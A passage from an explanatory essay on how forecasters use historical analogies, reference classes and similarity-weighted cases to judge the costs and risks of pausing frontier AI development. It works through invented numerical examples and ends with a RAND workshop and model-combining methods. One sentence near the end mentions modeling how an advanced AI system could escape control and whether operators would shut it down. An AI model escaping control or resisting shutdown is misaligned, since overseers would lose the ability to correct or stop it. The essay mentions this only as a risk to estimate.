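The older plan matters most here because a country without one might well let the paused work restart. But the "unclear" entry supports Barnett's worry about a pause with no agreed test for ending it. An official who had made these lists would spend less time on German history and more on how the AI law defines the end of the pause.

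The procedure doesn't produce a forecast, so nobody can score its accuracy. Judging it by how decisions turned out wouldn't work either, because a leader can make a good decision despite using analogies badly. According to The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May supported President Truman's initial decision to defend South Korea in 1950, although they thought he tended to draw false analogies from the past.

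NASA has published an outline for using history in decisions, which includes the useful step of identifying the feasible courses of action before looking at any analogy. George and Bennett describe a related method for comparing several cases, meant to discourage decision-makers from relying on a single analogy. The researcher asks the same questions about each case and ignores the rest of its history. For past delays, the questions might be how long the delay was meant to last, how long it did last, what people used in the meantime and whether progress recovered. Fixed questions make it harder for an advocate to dwell on deaths in one case and on lost income in another.

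### Asking experts for several cases

*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) describes a procedure for turning analogies into forecasts. It requires a description of the situation, a list of possible outcomes and some experts.

1. Each expert lists similar past cases.
2. The expert rates how similar each case is to the present situation.
3. The expert matches what happened in each case to one of the possible outcomes.
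4. An administrator derives the forecast from these answers, for example by taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

The experts supply the cases and ratings, and a rule turns these into a forecast. This makes it somewhat harder for the experts to work backwards from a conclusion, though one who knows the rule can still inflate a rating.

Green and Armstrong tested structured analogies on decisions that people had made in eight conflicts. Experts who simply gave their opinion were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. The figure rose to 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting the experts collaborate did not improve accuracy.

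The improvement from 32% to 46% is useful, but the procedure was still wrong more often than right. The 60% figure may also overstate the procedure's benefit, because experts who can name two relevant cases and have lived through one may forecast better by any method, and they may have found analogies mainly for the easier conflicts.

The procedure needs only a few past cases, so it could be used to forecast whether a six-month AI pause would end on time, end late or never end. It would be less suitable for estimating how much benefit a delay destroys, because experts disagree about the outcomes of the past cases. For example, one expert would record that American nuclear regulation caused thousands of deaths a year, and another that it caused a few hundred.

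### Starting from the record of similar cases

Reference class forecasting starts with a whole set of cases. In its original form, which Kahneman and Tversky (1977) set out in *Intuitive Prediction*, it has five steps:

1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to compare with the new one.
2. Find the average outcome in that class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the new case from its own details.
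4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average. The less predictable the outcomes are, the further it should move.

If k is the answer to step 4, the corrected estimate is:

estimate = class average + k × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Suppose someone guesses from the history of nuclear power that half of AI's benefits would never arrive after a two-year delay. If the average loss across delayed technologies were 10%, and k were 0.2, the corrected figure would be 18%. At a 3% discount rate, the total loss from the delay would fall from 53% of the value of AI's benefits to about 23%. These inputs are invented because nobody has measured the average loss for any class of delayed technologies.

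Kahneman and Tversky warned that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. They also thought it was of little use for "essentially unique" problems, where the forecaster has almost no comparable record to consult. One of their examples was the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000.

The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a tool for planning large projects. His version drops the intuitive estimate and places the new project in the distribution of past results. For example, past rail projects suggest that planners should add 40% to the initial estimate to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% to cut the risk of an overrun to one in ten. He presented the method's first practical use, on British transport projects including London's Crossrail. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, he notes that the American Planning Association endorsed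 the method in 2005.

Britain made the method mandatory for large projects in 2003, and *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compares results before and after. The average overrun was 38% across 50 large public projects before the change and 5% across 39 transport projects that the government approved after it. Park also found that 62% of the British projects stayed within budget, against a target of 50%. Among 68 American projects that used a different method, 53% stayed within budget, against a target of 70%.

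This record is good, but raising every budget by 31% would by itself have cut the average overrun from 38% to 5%, without making any project cheaper. More accurate budgets still help a government decide what it can afford. However, individual results varied widely, from 58% under budget to 176% over. A treasury that pays for dozens of roads can rely on the average, but a government deciding once whether to delay AI will get only one outcome, which could be far from the average.

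The British comparison has other weaknesses. Park's data leave out canceled projects and cost increases during planning. The earlier group also covered public projects of many kinds, while the later one covered only transport. With just 39 projects, the gap between 62% and 50% could be due to chance.

Flyvbjerg thought the method had little potential where planners deliberately understate costs to get approval. Kahneman thought it would work even then if an independent agency did the checking, because it draws directly on past results. The British record in Park's study favors Kahneman. But the British government had an agency that could impose a reference class on everyone. No such agency exists for the AI dispute, so advocates can still choose whichever class helps them.

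Evidence from other countries is more mixed. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive results, with several exceptions. A long study of a large Danish project found that the method did not improve cost estimates. In a study of 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects, the method would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones, and would not have improved economic performance overall. A cautious AI regulator that relied on such forecasts could likewise hold back models that would have done more good than harm.

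### Weighting cases by similarity

Reference class forecasting usually weights every case in the class equally and ignores cases outside it. *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler, instead weights each case in proportion to its similarity to the present problem. Their theory is meant for decisions in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone assign them probabilities. Their example was whether President Clinton should intervene in Bosnia. Supporters cited the Gulf War as a success, and opponents cited Vietnam.

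In their theory, a case consists of a problem q, the act a that someone chose, and the result r. The decision-maker gives each result a value u(r), which is positive for results worth repeating and negative for results to avoid. A similarity s(p, q), between 0 and 1, measures how closely the past problem resembles the present one, p. Gilboa and Schmeidler value an act by adding up the results of the cases in which someone chose it, with each result multiplied by its similarity:

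U(a) = Σ s(p, q) u(r)

The decision-maker chooses the act with the highest total.

Suppose a government is choosing whether to delay frontier AI or proceed, and remembers three cases. The values and similarities below are invented.

| Case | Act | Value of result | Similarity, first official | Similarity, second official |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Delay | −6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Recombinant DNA | Delay | +4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
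| Social media | Proceed | −2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

For the first official, delaying is worth 0.8 × (−6) + 0.2 × 4 = −4.0 and proceeding is worth 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8, so the first official proceeds. For the second, delaying is worth +2.0 and proceeding is still worth −0.8, so the second official delays. They agree about what happened in all three cases and how much each result matters. If the similarities for the two delay cases add up to 1, the choice switches from delaying to proceeding when the similarity for nuclear power rises above 0.48.

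The rule for combining the cases can also reverse the choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler discuss a variant that uses average results instead of totals. Suppose nuclear power has a weight of 0.55 and recombinant DNA 0.45. Delaying is then worth −1.5 under either rule, while proceeding is worth −0.8 using totals and −2 using averages. The official therefore proceeds when using totals and delays when using averages.

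An act that nobody has tried gets a total of zero. In this example, a legal waiting period before AI systems may improve their successors would score higher than proceeding only because nobody has tried it. A catastrophe that has never happened also adds nothing to any total, so the risk of extinction would get no weight in the theory unless some past case was used to represent it.

These are serious defects in a guide to AI policy, but they make the theory a fairly realistic description of how people argue. In the theory, similarity depends partly on whether a case comes to mind, so a case an official has forgotten gets zero weight.

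Similarity weights can still improve forecasts when there are many cases to weigh. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that weighting past films by similarity predicted film revenue better than regression models did. They also found that a reference class did better for private-equity investments than a few analogies familiar to the investor. There are many past films and investments to compare, and people can agree afterwards on how much money each one made.

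### Too few pauses to count

Delayed technologies are much scarcer. Of the five pauses discussed earlier (recombinant DNA, European crops, stem cells, German reactors and gain-of-function research), only the German one never ended. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from so few cases. It adds one imaginary pause that ended and one that never did, then takes the proportion. This gives two out of seven, or 29%, as the chance that the next pause never ends.

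That figure is very uncertain. If we start by assuming that every rate is equally likely, the true rate has a 90% chance of lying between 6% and 58%. In the earlier example of a two-year wait for a perfect safety test, launching AI at once became the better choice when the chance that the wait would become permanent passed about 6%. So five cases cannot show that the risk is low enough to justify the wait. Even with 15 past pauses, all of which had ended, the estimate would only fall to 5.9%.

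Laplace's rule is also a harsh test, because it starts at 50% before counting any cases. And the five pauses are not a fair sample. A search of research agencies' records for every temporary halt would probably find many that ended without anyone outside the field noticing.

Kahneman and Tversky suggested changing the unit of comparison as a partial remedy when cases seem too different to compare. The costs of building a bridge and a computer system have little in common, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets may be comparable. One could similarly compare how far pauses overran their planned length, but only two of the five, the recombinant DNA and German pauses, had a planned date.

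Narrowing a reference class makes its cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. Cantarelli and colleagues describe this problem for fusion power plants. Nobody has built one yet, so researchers who want to forecast the cost of a plant have to use other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Forecasters could do the same for AI, but they would first have to agree on what makes another technology similar to it.

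### Which class AI belongs to

People who disagree about AI usually put it in different classes. Those who call it a general-purpose technology compare it with electricity and the steam engine, which brought large benefits and long periods of disruption. Those who want strict controls compare it with nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens. People who doubt warnings of AI catastrophe group them with earlier predictions of catastrophe, most of which never came true. Some people who fear superintelligence think it has at most one or two precedents, such as the Industrial Revolution, because it would break so sharply with the past.

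The online essay *The Outside View's Domain* objects to settling such disputes by declaring that cases belong to the same class. In its invented dialogue, Plato argues that life follows death just as waking follows sleep. When the other speaker objects that these are different things, Plato replies that researchers have found the "outside view", meaning prediction from a class of similar cases, to be more accurate. But that research was about matters such as how long projects take, and it gives no reason to put death in the same class as sleep.

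Evidence that past cases forecast well in other fields is often a poor reason to group AI with earlier technologies. A student's last ten essays are a good guide to how long the next one will take because the same person is doing much the same work, and the British rail record is a good guide to the next railway for similar reasons. Neither example shows that the history of electricity is a good guide to AI systems that can do research on their own successors.

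Defenders of reference classes can fairly reply that planners always think their own project is unique. If any difference were enough to exclude a project from a class, no class would ever apply. A reasonable test is whether the difference affects what caused the past outcomes. For example, a country that builds all its reactors to one standard design has reason to expect lower costs than America's, but a country that only has a more confident project manager does not.

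By that test, AI can belong to different classes for different purposes. Electricity may be a good guide to how slowly businesses adopt AI, but it offers hardly any evidence about how long a pause would last, since governments did not pause electricity. Earlier research moratoria provide some evidence about the length of a pause, but none about how large AI's benefits would be. Much of the argument over the right class arises because people try to answer all these questions with one comparison.

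### RAND's experiment with history

A workshop in Washington on 12 June 2024 used several historical cases for a different purpose, to try to widen participants' ideas about AI policy. RAND organized it with the Long Run Institute, which supplied the cases. Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress. Most already had some connection with one of the organizers.

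The workshop used backcasting, in which people imagine a desirable future and work out how the world could have reached it. Two groups each received a description of 2045. In one, AI collected everyone's opinions and made direct democracy possible. In the other, ordinary people lived in harmony with AI-enhanced people. The groups worked out how their futures had come about, and then a journalist interviewed their spokespeople as if they had written bestsellers about what happened.

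In the morning, the groups mostly criticized the scenarios and proposed fairly familiar steps. Over lunch, the organizers presented three historical cases about new technologies, which concerned lost jobs, investment booms and crashes, and monopolies. In the afternoon, the groups revised their paths and discussed how twentieth-century institutions might have to change and how governments could regulate an industry that employs most of the experts.

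Lempert and colleagues think the history helped cause this shift. It may have, but the groups had also spent the morning learning their scenarios, and people often move from objections to larger questions as a day goes on. The workshop had no comparison group or formal evaluation. The organizers recommend surveying future participants before and after each workshop, and running some workshops without the historical cases.

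The exercise is of little use for estimating the cost of delay, because none of the three cases was about a delayed technology. It also deliberately left out existential risk, so participants did not have to weigh lost benefits against a catastrophe. One scenario assumed that regulation had helped keep AI from reaching human-level general intelligence while the world economy still grew twentyfold, which would take growth of roughly 16% a year for 20 years. Participants questioned this figure, and accepting it means assuming that restricting AI costs very little.

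The participants disagreed about what history shows. Some suggested that regulation had killed innovation in railroads, while others blamed the unions. Both groups had the same case studies, so adding more cases would not have resolved the dispute.

A later workshop could apply the method directly to delaying AI development. One group could start from a 2045 in which a pause had worked, and another from a 2045 in which people regretted it. Each would have to explain when the pause ended, who ended it and what researchers had learned by then. The exercise could expose missing steps in a plan, such as giving someone the authority to end the pause, but it would not show how likely either outcome is.

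### When to build a model instead

*Deciding How to Decide* (2015) bases the choice of method on how well people understand what determines success, how well they can predict the range of outcomes, and whether the relevant information is in one place or scattered. It recommends using several analogies more often than decision-makers do. People who understand the causes well need analogies less and can calculate the result directly.

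An AI delay involves questions of both kinds. Arithmetic is enough to show that a benefit two years late loses about 6% of its value at a 3% discount rate. A model is also better than a historical case for estimating how much computing power companies would accumulate during a pause, because analysts can count chips and measure how fast training becomes more efficient. But the record of earlier legislatures is about the best evidence available on whether a legislature will renew a pause, which no model derived from chips can predict.

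Past cases can supply some of a model's inputs, such as how long a pause is likely to last or what share of benefits might never arrive. They can also correct an estimate that rests only on what a law says. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Bordley took a starting estimate from a reference class and updated it with a model. The combined forecast had a smaller error than either the reference class or the model alone, although Bordley tested it only on simulated decisions.

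Suppose a model based on the terms of a law predicts a two-year pause, with a typical error of two years. Suppose also that similar past pauses lasted five years on average, and that using this average as a forecast has a typical error of four years. If the two errors are independent, each estimate should be weighted by one divided by the square of its error. The model's estimate then gets four times the weight of the historical average, and the combined estimate is 2.6 years, with a typical error of about 1.8 years. This method works badly when some pauses never end, since even a few of those can make the average meaningless. It is better to estimate the chance of a permanent pause separately and use the average only for pauses that end.

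No past technology has caused the kind of catastrophe that people fear from AI, so forecasters would have to estimate its probability by modeling how an advanced system could escape control, using tests of real systems as evidence for each step. Past accidents can inform some of those steps. For instance, the record of industrial disasters shows how often operators ignore alarms, which is relevant to whether a company would shut down a valuable AI model after a warning.

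A model built this way can show which historical question is worth more research. If the decision is the same whether a pause lasts one year or five, there is little point debating which past pause is the best match. If the decision changes when the chance of a permanent pause rises from 5% to 10%, researchers should look for more past pauses, including forgotten ones, to estimate that chance better. In 1976, when American officials were planning to vaccinate the whole country against swine flu, an adviser asked what evidence would make them change course. Officials could ask the same question before an AI pause begins and write the answer into the law that creates the pause.
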